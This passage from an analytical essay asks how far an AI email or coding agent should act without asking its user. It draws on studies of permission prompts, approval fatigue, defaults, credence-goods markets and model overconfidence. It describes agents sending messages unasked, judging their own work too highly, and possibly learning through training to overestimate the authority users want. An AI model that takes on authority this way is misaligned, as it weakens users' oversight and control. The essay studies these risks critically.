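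Pochampally's results also show that accuracy figures can mislead. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios. A crude keyword rule, written after the fact to make this point, agreed with their majority more often than eight of the ten models did, yet it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The model that agreed most with the students acted just as often when the stakes rose. Likewise, a system that predicts Ana's wishes could score well because most of her mail is harmless, and still treat the message to her landlord like the rest. The students agreed unanimously on only about half of the 156 scenarios, so there may often be no single right answer for a model to match, which is a reason to ask what the particular user wants.

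### Why one level per person is too coarse

Wu and colleagues' predictor was least accurate for the people whose permissions varied most. One participant readily shared data for smart home, travel and health tasks but mostly refused for social, finance and shopping tasks, and the predictor was right 49% of the time. The team suspects that it inferred a general willingness to share from one group of tasks and applied it to the other. For a participant whose permissions hardly varied, it was right 98% of the time. One delegation level could be enough for someone who treats all tasks alike, but only 8.9% of participants had the same preferences in every area the study tested.

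Areas of life are still too broad for predicting what a person wants to delegate. Among travel tasks, participants chose "always share" for 44% of requests by a calendar but 18% of requests by cloud storage, where they kept passport scans and visa records. Ana probably wants different levels of delegation for replies to newsletters, replies to colleagues, and emails about money or her lease. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on personal agents, similarly describes a scheme in which one agent can work at different levels of autonomy in different domains, and the user can withdraw the delegation at any level.

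Finer levels need more evidence, though. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. If an agent starts with no information about a kind of message and Ana approves *n* of them in a row, the estimated probability that she will approve the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight approvals this is exactly 0.9, so if the estimate must exceed 0.9, the agent needs nine before it may send that kind unasked. With ten kinds of message it needs at least 90 answers, and any refusal raises that number. For messages that could do enough harm to call for a threshold of 0.99, it needs 99 approvals in a row, which may take years.

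Collaborative filtering can use other people's answers in place of the ones Ana hasn't given. It works best on matters where people agree. The permission predictor was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but right only 59% of the time about payment details, on which participants split sharply. When the collaborative filter made a wrong suggestion, the language model still tended to follow it, so people with unusual wishes would get the settings of a group to which they don't belong. For the messages that matter most, the agent will often have too little evidence of either kind, and it should keep asking.

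### Learning from use

A system can learn these levels from what people say or from what they do. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind explicit preferences and the second implicit ones. Explicit preferences are informative but scarce, since few people write out instructions for every case, so agents rely on implicit signals. LookOut used a simple one. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program filed that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. This was good evidence because the user had acted on her own initiative. An email agent can learn in a similar way from which drafts Ana sends unchanged, rewrites or deletes.

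The agents that *Avatar Intelligence* describes rely more on fixed boundaries. Grok Bot works through a user's applications and comes back when it needs approval. Muse asks permission for actions such as sending messages or making purchases, and OpenAI's dots returns decisions that need human judgment to the user. As described, these agents ask based on the kind of action, not on past approvals. The act-or-ask rule would give similar results if the designer assigned a high harm to every action in those categories. The drawback is that someone who has approved 200 harmless messages still has to approve the next one.

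*Avatar Intelligence* anticipates agents that need less of this supervision and proposes an index of progress toward them. The index is the value an agent delivers, minus its running costs and a penalty for the human effort of overseeing it. If the delivered value stays the same, every additional question lowers the score. This is the simple act-or-ask rule with *v* set to zero, unless the measure of value includes the user's wish to decide. A company guided by such an index would count fewer questions as progress even for a person who wanted to be asked. *Proactive Service Agents* is more cautious and treats trust, engagement and acceptance as observations to interpret rather than as rewards to maximize automatically.

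After nine approvals, the agent could state the habit it has learned as a rule in plain words, such as "send replies that accept a meeting with a colleague during working hours", and Ana could accept it, narrow it or turn it down. There is some evidence that an explicit rule would also make the agent more dependable. In Pochampally's tests, three models that received a written policy decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Without one, all ten models in the main study stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings aren't fully comparable, because the models with tools chose their own actions and may sometimes have picked milder ones. Even so, an agent may correctly predict that Ana wants to be asked and still act without asking her.

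## What approvals and silence show about a person's wishes

Ana's agent can draw on four kinds of evidence about how much she wants to delegate. She can state a rule, such as "never write to my landlord without asking". She can approve a message when the agent asks. She can leave a setting unchanged. She can later endorse or regret something the agent did. Approvals and unchanged settings are the most common, but also the hardest to interpret.

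### Rules people write

A rule is usually more deliberate than an approval, because the person makes it before the agent proposes anything and means it to cover later cases. It can show which actions she would allow, including ones the agent has never tried. But she has to foresee those cases, and many people would rather not commit to a rule in advance.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software each supervise a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for what the person had asked for, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far.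 A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When an "ask" rule required them to decide on an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action and 46% in the group with the AI reviewer. The experiment can't establish why the rates differ. People with rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask", Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups, and no real money or mail was at stake.

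For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only two chose "allow", yet 17 of those 23 then let the agent read their private messages. These choices can be consistent, because someone can want to be asked every time and still usually say yes, as Ana does with the replies to her landlord. If an agent treats her approvals as a change to her rule and stops asking, it takes away the decision she chose to keep.

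People do write permissive rules, but often to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing everything that runs through the programming language Python. (The post leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules.) 62% had either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

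These figures may not be strong evidence that people want to delegate, because people may loosen approval rules out of dislike for the prompts they get now. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users set up such blanket rules for convenience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who accept the risk of turning off every prompt because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 80 involved automatic approval. People who loosen the rules might want more control if the agent asked fewer and better questions.

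### What an approval is worth

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in an August post that they accepted 97%. The agent may have improved, users may have grown less attentive, or the prompts may have reached different people, since users who loosen their settings see fewer of them. But users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do.

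An approval shows that a person didn't stop an action, but it shows that she wanted the action only if she read and understood the prompt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%). Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about prompts said they had become less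 careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

Someone who reads every prompt can still approve something she doesn't want. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. Ana would have the same problem if her agent asked "Send reply to landlord?" without showing her the reply.

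Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

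Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the check would have allowed. Both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110, so adding the testers' decisions to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

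Anthropic ran this study and published it in the post that announced the automated check as the new default on several plans, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command couldn't harm anything of theirs, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. People probably guard their own files more carefully. The decline over a session should depend less on the artificial setting, because testers faced that setting throughout. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the early commands got through too.

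If Ana were as inattentive as the testers, her approvals would be weak evidence of what she wants. Suppose she either wants her agent to send a certain kind of message or doesn't, and the agent starts out thinking both equally likely. She always approves messages she wants sent, and she catches unwanted ones 13.6% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that she wants them sent by 1/0.864, or about 1.16. After nine approvals in a row, the rule of succession gives a tenth approval a probability above 90%, but the probability that she wants these messages sent is only 79%. It would take 16 approvals to pass 90%, or 43 if she catches only 5% of unwanted messages. A single refusal would show that she doesn't want them sent, because she always approves the ones she wants.

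### Contentment or reflex

A 97% approval rate could mean that people trust the agent with good reason and mean their approvals, or that they have stopped reading the requests. The rate alone can't distinguish these cases because it depends on how many of the proposed actions a person would refuse if she thought about them and how many of those she stops, and both are unknown. The combinations below all produce the same rate, assuming that she never refuses an action she wants.

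| Unwanted actions per 100 prompts | Share of these she stops | Approval rate | Unwanted actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 7 |
| 22 | 13.6% | 97% | 19 |

The last row, which uses the testers' rate, is hard to believe. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so users are unlikely to object to 22% of prompts. Real users therefore probably stop a larger share of unwanted actions than the testers did, but nobody has published the actual share.

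Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts, and suspects that many people approve the prompts reflexively. That is plausible, but people who are happy to delegate might behave the same way, arguing about the plan and then letting the agent carry out the steps once they agree. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. Still, the 39% rejection rate is evidence that users don't agree to whatever Claude proposes.

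The behavior of experienced users gives some support to the view that approvals reflect contentment. In an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Wu, Wermke and colleagues note that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to do. However, people who disliked the agent may have quit before becoming experienced users.

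Better data could show whether people approve actions because they are content or by reflex. Researchers could plant harmless but clearly unwanted requests in people's real work, with their consent, and count how many they reject. They could also measure response times, since an unusual request should slow down people who are content but have little effect on those who answer by reflex. If the agent got worse at a task, approvals from contented users should fall soon afterwards. Finally, researchers could show people a random sample of actions they had approved, along with what each one did, and ask whether they would approve them again.

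What an approval shows about a person's wishes may well differ from one prompt to the next. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of participants said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so a quick yes to reading a file may be a sensible way to save attention. Interviewees also described approving without much thought when they were rushing to deliver something. An agent that learned from their approvals would need to know the circumstances of each one. The study concludes that repeated clicks on "allow" aren't enough for a system to assume the person wants it to decide the same way in future.

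### Settings people leave alone

An unchanged setting is even weaker evidence, because the person may never have made a decision. Suppose that 40% of people choose "send unasked" when they start on "draft only", and that making it the default raises its uptake to 67%, an increase equal to the average of 27 percentage points found for defaults. A company that started everyone on "send unasked" would see 67% stay, and one that started everyone on "draft only" would see 60% stay. Each could report that most of its customers like the setting they have, but the result would mostly reflect the default it chose.

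About 27 people in 100 would keep whichever of the two settings they started with, so their silence is no evidence of which they prefer. Another 40 would switch to sending if they didn't start with it, and 33 would switch away if they did, so switching shows what these people prefer. A company with a single default sees only one of these two groups switch.

How much silence shows depends on how many dissatisfied people change the setting. In the earlier example, 60 people in 100 wanted only drafts and 40 wanted unasked sending. Suppose all 100 start on "send unasked" and a quarter of the 60 switch. Of the 85 who stay, 40 want that setting, or 47%, which is only seven points more than the 40% the company already knew about. If every dissatisfied person switched, staying would prove that someone wanted the setting, but some may not switch because bad messages sent unasked are easy to miss.

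The setting also affects what other evidence the agent can collect. If Ana starts on "ask before sending", the agent can learn from her refusals where it goes wrong. If she starts on "send unasked", she sees no prompts to refuse, so the agent's record will contain few objections even if she would have had many. This matters if the agent uses that record to choose its later settings.

Claude Code now starts people on several plans in auto mode unless they have picked another mode, so the share of people using it should rise whether or not they prefer it. This will make the usage figures harder to interpret. The choices of people who turned auto mode on before the change are better evidence, but only about the sort of people who change settings. To learn what the others want, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar people to different starting modes or ask some of them to choose with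 no default.

Asking people whether they feel in control may not help much. In Yan's experiment, all three groups reported similarly high control, although the people who wrote their own rules allowed more of the actions nobody had asked for.

### Regret and endorsement afterwards

People can regret an action they never had the chance to refuse, so regret can reveal a wish that approvals and settings miss. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They used it to find a tuition deadline in a folder, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent on five-point scales and described what had felt most confusing or risky.

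In the email task, OpenClaw wrote and sent the email without showing it to the students first. Their wish that the agent had asked before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Their trust was 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, even though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a safeguard to stop it before the final step. So someone who explicitly tells an agent to act may still want to approve the action before it happens.

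The researchers had rated the submission check as the highest-stakes task, but it produced no such reaction, probably because the agent only identified the file and the student still had to submit it. The schedule caused some milder regret, with eight students surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

The study can't show that the missing preview was the only cause. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some of the discomfort may have come from its quality. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with one agent, made-up documents and a test account. The researchers expect stronger reactions to real emails, which is plausible but untested. They collected the ratings within minutes, so the study doesn't show whether the students would have felt the same after a month of emails that went well.

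Regret is imperfect evidence of a person's wishes. People feel it only when they notice what the agent did, and a bad outcome can make them regret a reasonable decision to delegate. Similarly, people who have lived with a setting for months may endorse it mainly because they are used to it.

An agent also has to work out what the user regrets. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, counts regret only if the user connects it to having deferred to the AI's judgement, so regret over a technical or factual error is excluded. Ana's agent would need to make a similar distinction. If she writes "I wish you hadn't sent that", she may dislike the wording, the timing, or not being asked first. Better drafting could fix the wording, but if she minded not being asked, the agent should go back to "ask before sending" for messages of that kind, however good its drafts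 are.

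## When the AI that predicts the wish also does the work

Approvals, silence and regret can all be interpreted in more than one way, so it matters who interprets them. Suppose Ana's agent reviews her record and concludes that she would like "send unasked". The agent then gains authority based on its own judgment that she wanted to give it. Customers face a similar problem when the mechanic who inspects their car also sells them the repair.

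### What counts as a self-set default

A self-set default is a delegation level that an AI chooses for itself by predicting what the person wants, or that a predictor from the same maker chooses for it. The definition excludes settings that involve no prediction about the individual, such as a single starting mode for every customer, even one that gives the AI a lot of freedom. It also excludes predictions about anything other than the AI's own role. An agent that guesses Ana prefers short replies is personalizing its work, but it isn't deciding how much it may do without her.

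The predictor can be closer to the delegate or further from it.

| Who predicts | In Ana's case | Self-set default? |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate | The model that writes her replies also estimates whether she wants them sent unasked | Yes |
| Another model of the same maker | A separate model studies her record and sets the level | Yes |
| An outside party | A company with no stake in the agent sets the level | No |
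| Nobody | Ana writes rules for what the agent may send | No |

Real products may fall between these rows. The permission predictor that Wu and colleagues assume to be trustworthy could be a same-maker predictor or an outside one, depending on who builds it. An outside company would not be truly independent if it earned a commission for every customer it moved to "send unasked". Written rules can also leave some prediction to the agent. If Ana writes "ask me about anything important", the agent has to predict what she considers important.

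### The argument in premises

The worry about self-set defaults rests on four premises:

1. The starting setting largely fixes the delegation level that a person ends up with.
2. The predictor chooses the starting setting.
3. The predictor, its maker or its training signal gains from more delegation.
4. The person cannot easily check the prediction.

If these premises are true, the delegation level will tend to be higher than the person wants. This is a tendency across many users, so some people may still get less delegation than they would like.

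The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that a party with something to gain, and nobody checking, will favor itself, though perhaps only slightly and without meaning to. Economists have studied this tendency for decades in markets where the seller also diagnoses what the customer needs.

### How far the starting setting decides the outcome

Defaults influence choices by very different amounts in different settings. Sunstein describes an unplanned experiment with car insurance in which the effect was large. New Jersey's standard policy was cheaper and didn't include the full right to sue, which drivers could add for a higher premium. Pennsylvania's standard policy included that right, and drivers could give it up to save money. About 20% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right to sue, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. If drivers in both states had the same wishes, about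 55 in 100 kept whichever policy they started with, and the other 45 or so had a preference strong enough to outweigh the default.

People who use an email agent are likely to notice a setting that is too cautious sooner than one that is too permissive. The first premise is therefore most plausible when the predicted level is too high, which is the case the argument is about.

### Formal and real authority

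A maker could try to avoid the second premise by presenting its prediction to Ana as a suggestion: "You would probably like 'send unasked'. Is that OK?" Ana would then choose, but she may still have little control over the result, for reasons that Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out for companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent, such as a manager, to look into several possible projects. The principal can carry out one of them or none. Each side can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal gains *B* from her own favorite project and, on average, α*B* from the agent's favorite, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's choice serves her. If she keeps the formal right to decide,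 her expected gain before subtracting the cost of her effort is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*.

With probability *E* she knows enough to pick her own favorite. Otherwise she accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because an uninformed choice could turn out much worse. In those cases the agent has real authority, although she could overrule it at any time.

Suppose that 10% of the time Ana works out for herself which setting suits her, that her agent always has a proposal, and that α is 0.8. The agent's proposal then determines the setting the other 90% of the time, and she gets 0.1*B* + 0.9 × 0.8*B* = 0.82*B*. Accepting the proposals is sensible, since she would get only 0.1*B* if she refused them, but she still loses 18% of what a fully informed choice would give her.

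She might not look more closely because, in the model, the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to (1 − α*e*) × *B*, which is 0.2*B* here. If the agent improved until α was 0.95, the benefit would fall to 0.05*B*, and she would check even less. So a better predictor gains more real authority, and she is less likely to find its remaining errors.

Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole point out that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives. A new user who wants to start answering mail is in much the same position when a setup screen offers a setting. She has the right to change it later, which Aghion and Tirole would call contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision with some trouble. She will change the setting only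 if she discovers a loss that outweighs the trouble of changing it, so a setting that is slightly too permissive can last indefinitely.

In a company, a boss who gives up control benefits because subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled. This probably matters much less for an AI agent, which has no obvious reason to predict Ana's wishes less carefully because she overruled it last week. The main benefit left for Ana is the time she saves.

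Real authority also affects how much the agent has reason to disclose. In the model, a subordinate can give the principal information that makes checking easier. When the principal holds the right to decide, the subordinate gains from doing so only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the share of its own best outcome that it gets from the principal's favorite project and *e* is the probability that it is informed. An agent with *e* at 0.95 would therefore withhold the information even if β were 0.9. This result assumes that the agent pursues a benefit of its own, and that assumption is the most disputed part of the argument.

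### Whether anyone gains from more delegation

A language model has no salary or career and may have no interest in doing more of Ana's work, but the third premise can still hold if its maker gains. A company that charges by usage earns more when its agent does more. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing, though it may still want customers to depend on its product. Makers also have reasons to be cautious, such as avoiding blame for a disastrous email, and Claude asks by default before sending email through Gmail. Because makers' interests differ, the third premise has to be checked for each product.

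Training can produce a similar bias without anyone intending it. If training rewards completed tasks, and asking a question leaves a task incomplete, a model that asks less will score better. It could learn to overestimate how much people want it to do because those estimates led to completed tasks.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had language models act as expert sellers in a simple market, to see how they behave when their role gives them an interest. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and didn't know which. A cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 units, solved only small problems, while an expensive one, which cost 6, solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6. Only the seller could tell which treatment the buyer needed.

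When sellers had no duty to solve the problem and models played both sides, no transactions succeeded. The selling models set high prices and planned to cheat, and the buying models didn't trust them. Sellers cheated less when their objective included other people's interests. In other rounds, human sellers could let a model sell for them and choose its objective. By far the most popular choices were efficiency and pure self-interest. When buyers could see these objectives, sellers whose models took others into account won much of the business, but when they couldn't, the gain in efficiency disappeared.

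These models played a one-shot game with payoffs for the seller. Ana's agent has no such payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that an email agent would try to enlarge its role. But it suggests that whether a model serves the customer depends heavily on the objective somebody gives it, and that hiding the objective does harm even when many sellers choose a decent one.

### Sellers who diagnose

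Economists call a good or service a credence good when buyers can't judge, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives repairs and medical treatment as examples. A mechanic can replace more parts than necessary (overtreatment), do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), or charge for work he never did (overcharging). A delegation level higher than Ana wants resembles overtreatment. She can see that the replies were fine but not whether the agent needed to send them without her.

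*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) reports a field experiment that directly measured overtreatment by Swiss dentists. The researchers sent one young man with minor tooth decay to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. Swiss guidelines advise against a filling when decay hasn't gone beyond the enamel, as his hadn't, and four dentists who advised the team independently agreed that he needed no treatment. He brought the same x-ray to every visit and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and, if the dentist proposed treatment, a cost estimate.

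Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. They each proposed one to six fillings and together named 13 different teeth. Dentists with free time recommended unnecessary fillings more often, and each extra day of waiting for an appointment was associated with a drop of more than one percentage point in the chance of such a recommendation. In half the visits the patient mentioned that he had uploaded the x-ray to an internet platform and expected a second opinion, but this made no significant difference.

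The experiment supports the unstated step in the argument only as a tendency, since 72% of the dentists gave the right advice although they could have earned more by giving wrong advice. The design can't show what the others believed. The advisers thought the case left hardly any room for error, and the link with free appointments suggests that money played a part, but a dentist with an empty afternoon may also sincerely find more to treat. The results come from one patient with one condition, and the link with waiting times is a correlation.

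Patients who can check a diagnosis seem to do better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, though doctors' families may also be healthier. In another study, researchers sent test patients with flu-like complaints to Chinese hospitals, where doctors received kickbacks on drugs. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, the share who got an antibiotic fell from 64% to 39% when the patient signaled that he knew about inappropriate antibiotic use. That patient could rely on a general fact about flu, whereas the Zurich patient had to trust someone else's assessment of his teeth.

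Unlike the patient, Ana can ask herself whether she wants to approve messages to her landlord. This is a good reply to the fourth premise for the kinds of message she has thought about. But the right setting also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how heavily it weighs them, and she can't learn either of those by reflecting on what she wants.

People also tend to share the data an agent appears to need. Wu and colleagues asked participants which data a task required and then whether they would share it. When participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. When they recognized it as unnecessary, they still shared it in more than a third of cases. They did so despite the team's warning, although no real data was at stake.

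### Whether customers would punish the maker

A maker whose agent keeps sending unwanted messages should lose customers, and this might keep the maker honest when it sets defaults. Dulleck and colleagues tested several such pressures in a laboratory market with 936 participants. They varied whether sellers had to solve the buyer's problem (liability), whether buyers could verify what they received, whether they could recognize sellers from earlier trades, and whether they could choose among several sellers.

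Liability greatly improved the results, while verification and reputation helped little at best. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often delivered too little. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, also found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though the sellers could build reputations.

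Liability in the experiment of Dulleck and colleagues ruled out only undertreatment, so a seller could still provide an expensive treatment to someone who needed a cheap one. Similarly, requiring the maker of Ana's agent to deliver adequate replies wouldn't stop the agent from sending them unasked. To prevent that, makers would have to be liable for unauthorized sending.

These markets were brief and had no press coverage, so they leave out the scandals that can ruin a real company. An agent that emailed a customer's medical records to her employer would seriously harm its maker. But customers are much less likely to leave over a setting that is a little too permissive for many of them.

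### Whether the delegate knows its own reliability best

One could argue that the agent is the best judge of work Ana can't check, because it has access to every draft and to its own uncertainty about the facts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code), and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the probability that the patch solved the problem.

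| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. Given one patch that worked and one that failed, the working one had the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch raises the judge's confidence.

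A maker can correct some of this overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, adjusting the estimates with a standard statistical method cut the average gap between estimated and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjustment lowers the estimates but doesn't help identify which patches will fail. When told to look for bugs, the judge gave an estimate of 70% or more to 45% of failed patches, down from 72%. So a delegate's confidence in its own work depends partly on how its maker phrases the question.

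Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their successes better than chance. When failure was costly, the models' decisions about which tasks to take on were roughly rational given their estimates, but the decisions were still poor because the estimates were too high. Some models became less overconfident after failing, but others did not.

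Neither study measured how well a model predicts whether someone wants to delegate. But the probability that Ana wants a reply sent as written depends partly on whether the reply is good, so an agent that is overconfident about its work will also estimate that probability too high. Suppose the agent estimates it at 0.92 when it is really 0.7. The agent calculates an expected loss of 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 from sending the reply without asking, which is less than the loss of 3 from asking, so it sends the reply. The true expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9. These tests used models from late 2025, and a later model that succeeds more often with the same confidence would be less overconfident.

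### How a level can be too high without a false prediction

Even perfect predictions can lead to too much delegation, because the agent also needs to know how much Ana minds each kind of mistake. Under the act-or-ask rule, Ana's weights of 3 for a question and 30 for an unwanted message give a threshold of 0.9 for sending unasked. If the agent instead uses weights of 6 and 15, its threshold falls to 1 − 6/15 = 0.6.

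Take 100 messages that each have an 80% chance of being wanted, and suppose that exactly 80 are.

| | Ana's weights | The agent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of a question | 3 | 6 |
| Harm of an unwanted message | 30 | 15 |
| Threshold for sending unasked | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Loss from asking about all 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Loss from sending all 100 unasked | 600 | 300 |

Sending all the messages leaves Ana 300 units better off by the agent's weights but 300 units worse off by her own. Twenty people also receive a message she didn't want to send. Anyone who tested the agent's predictions would still find them exactly right.

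With these weights, the agent would never have to ask Ana anything. Leaving a wanted reply in the drafts folder counts as a loss of 10 units, so when the probability that she wants the reply sent is 0.6, drafting, asking and sending all have an expected loss of 6. Drafting is best below that probability and sending is best above it. Ana would want the agent to ask whenever the probability is between 0.3 and 0.9. Instead, it sends without asking between 0.6 and 0.9, and between 0.3 and 0.6 it leaves her with drafts she would rather have approved with one click.

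Neither mistake has to be large. The threshold would be 0.8 if the agent got only the burden of a question wrong, or only the harm. Each estimate is off by a factor of two, and together they make the ratio of burden to harm four times too high.

An AI that sincerely tries to follow Ana's wishes can make this mistake because the evidence about the two weights is uneven. If she sighs at a prompt, dismisses it quickly or complains that the agent asks too much, the agent can learn from it the same day. An unwanted message may do its harm weeks later, when her sister stops calling, and the agent may never learn why. A system that gives both kinds of evidence equal credit will probably overestimate the burden of questions and underestimate the harm of mistakes. It can do this without any interest in a larger role, so the argument's conclusion can hold even where the third premise is false.

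An agent could also overestimate the harm of a mistake and ask too often, which many people complain about. But Ana sees every unnecessary question, so she is more likely to correct this error than the opposite one.

### What separating the predictor changes

Moving the prediction from the delegate to another model from the same company has a limited effect. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave estimates 23 percentage points higher for patches written by its own model than for patches by another company's model. Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Every pairing of writer and judge was overconfident, so favoritism toward a model's own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. The same company would also probably decide how heavily the new predictor weighs questions and mistakes.

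An outside predictor would remove the maker's influence over those weights, but it might make the same errors. Kaddour and colleagues had the three models, each from a different company, predict success before any work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those agreements. Using a rival's model to set Ana's delegation level could therefore look like getting a second opinion while adding little independent information.

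Separation may help more when it removes a financial reward. In a study of Chinese hospitals by Lu, reported by Gottschalk and colleagues, doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients than to uninsured ones, but only when they received kickbacks. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on a drug influenced what they prescribed, although they also gave up some profit to save patients money.

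But separating diagnosis from treatment can lose useful knowledge. Dulleck and colleagues mention research on heart disease by Afendulis and Kessler, who found that combining the two made treatment more expensive and, under some conditions, improved patients' health. An agent that writes Ana's mail every day will notice things about her that an outside predictor would miss unless it read her mail too.

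If Ana writes the rules herself, she sets many of the weights directly. "Never write to my landlord without asking" has the same effect as assigning infinite harm to one kind of message. But the maker's training may still influence how the agent applies her vaguer instructions. *Behavioural feasible set* uses the term "stacked delegation" for handing judgment to a system whose limits another party has already set. It compared versions of an open model before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model toward values its maker chooses, such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The tests used management decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about email. But they suggest that an instruction such as "be more careful with family" might change Ana's agent less than she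 expects, and that she would have no way to see how much change its maker had allowed.

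## Automated approval in Claude Code as a test case

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI model answers permission prompts in place of a person. Auto mode was opt-in at first, but six months later it was the default for anyone who hadn't picked another mode. Almost all the figures about it come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how they look, but the company has published enough detail to test the argument about self-set defaults on a real product.

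### From opt-in preview to default

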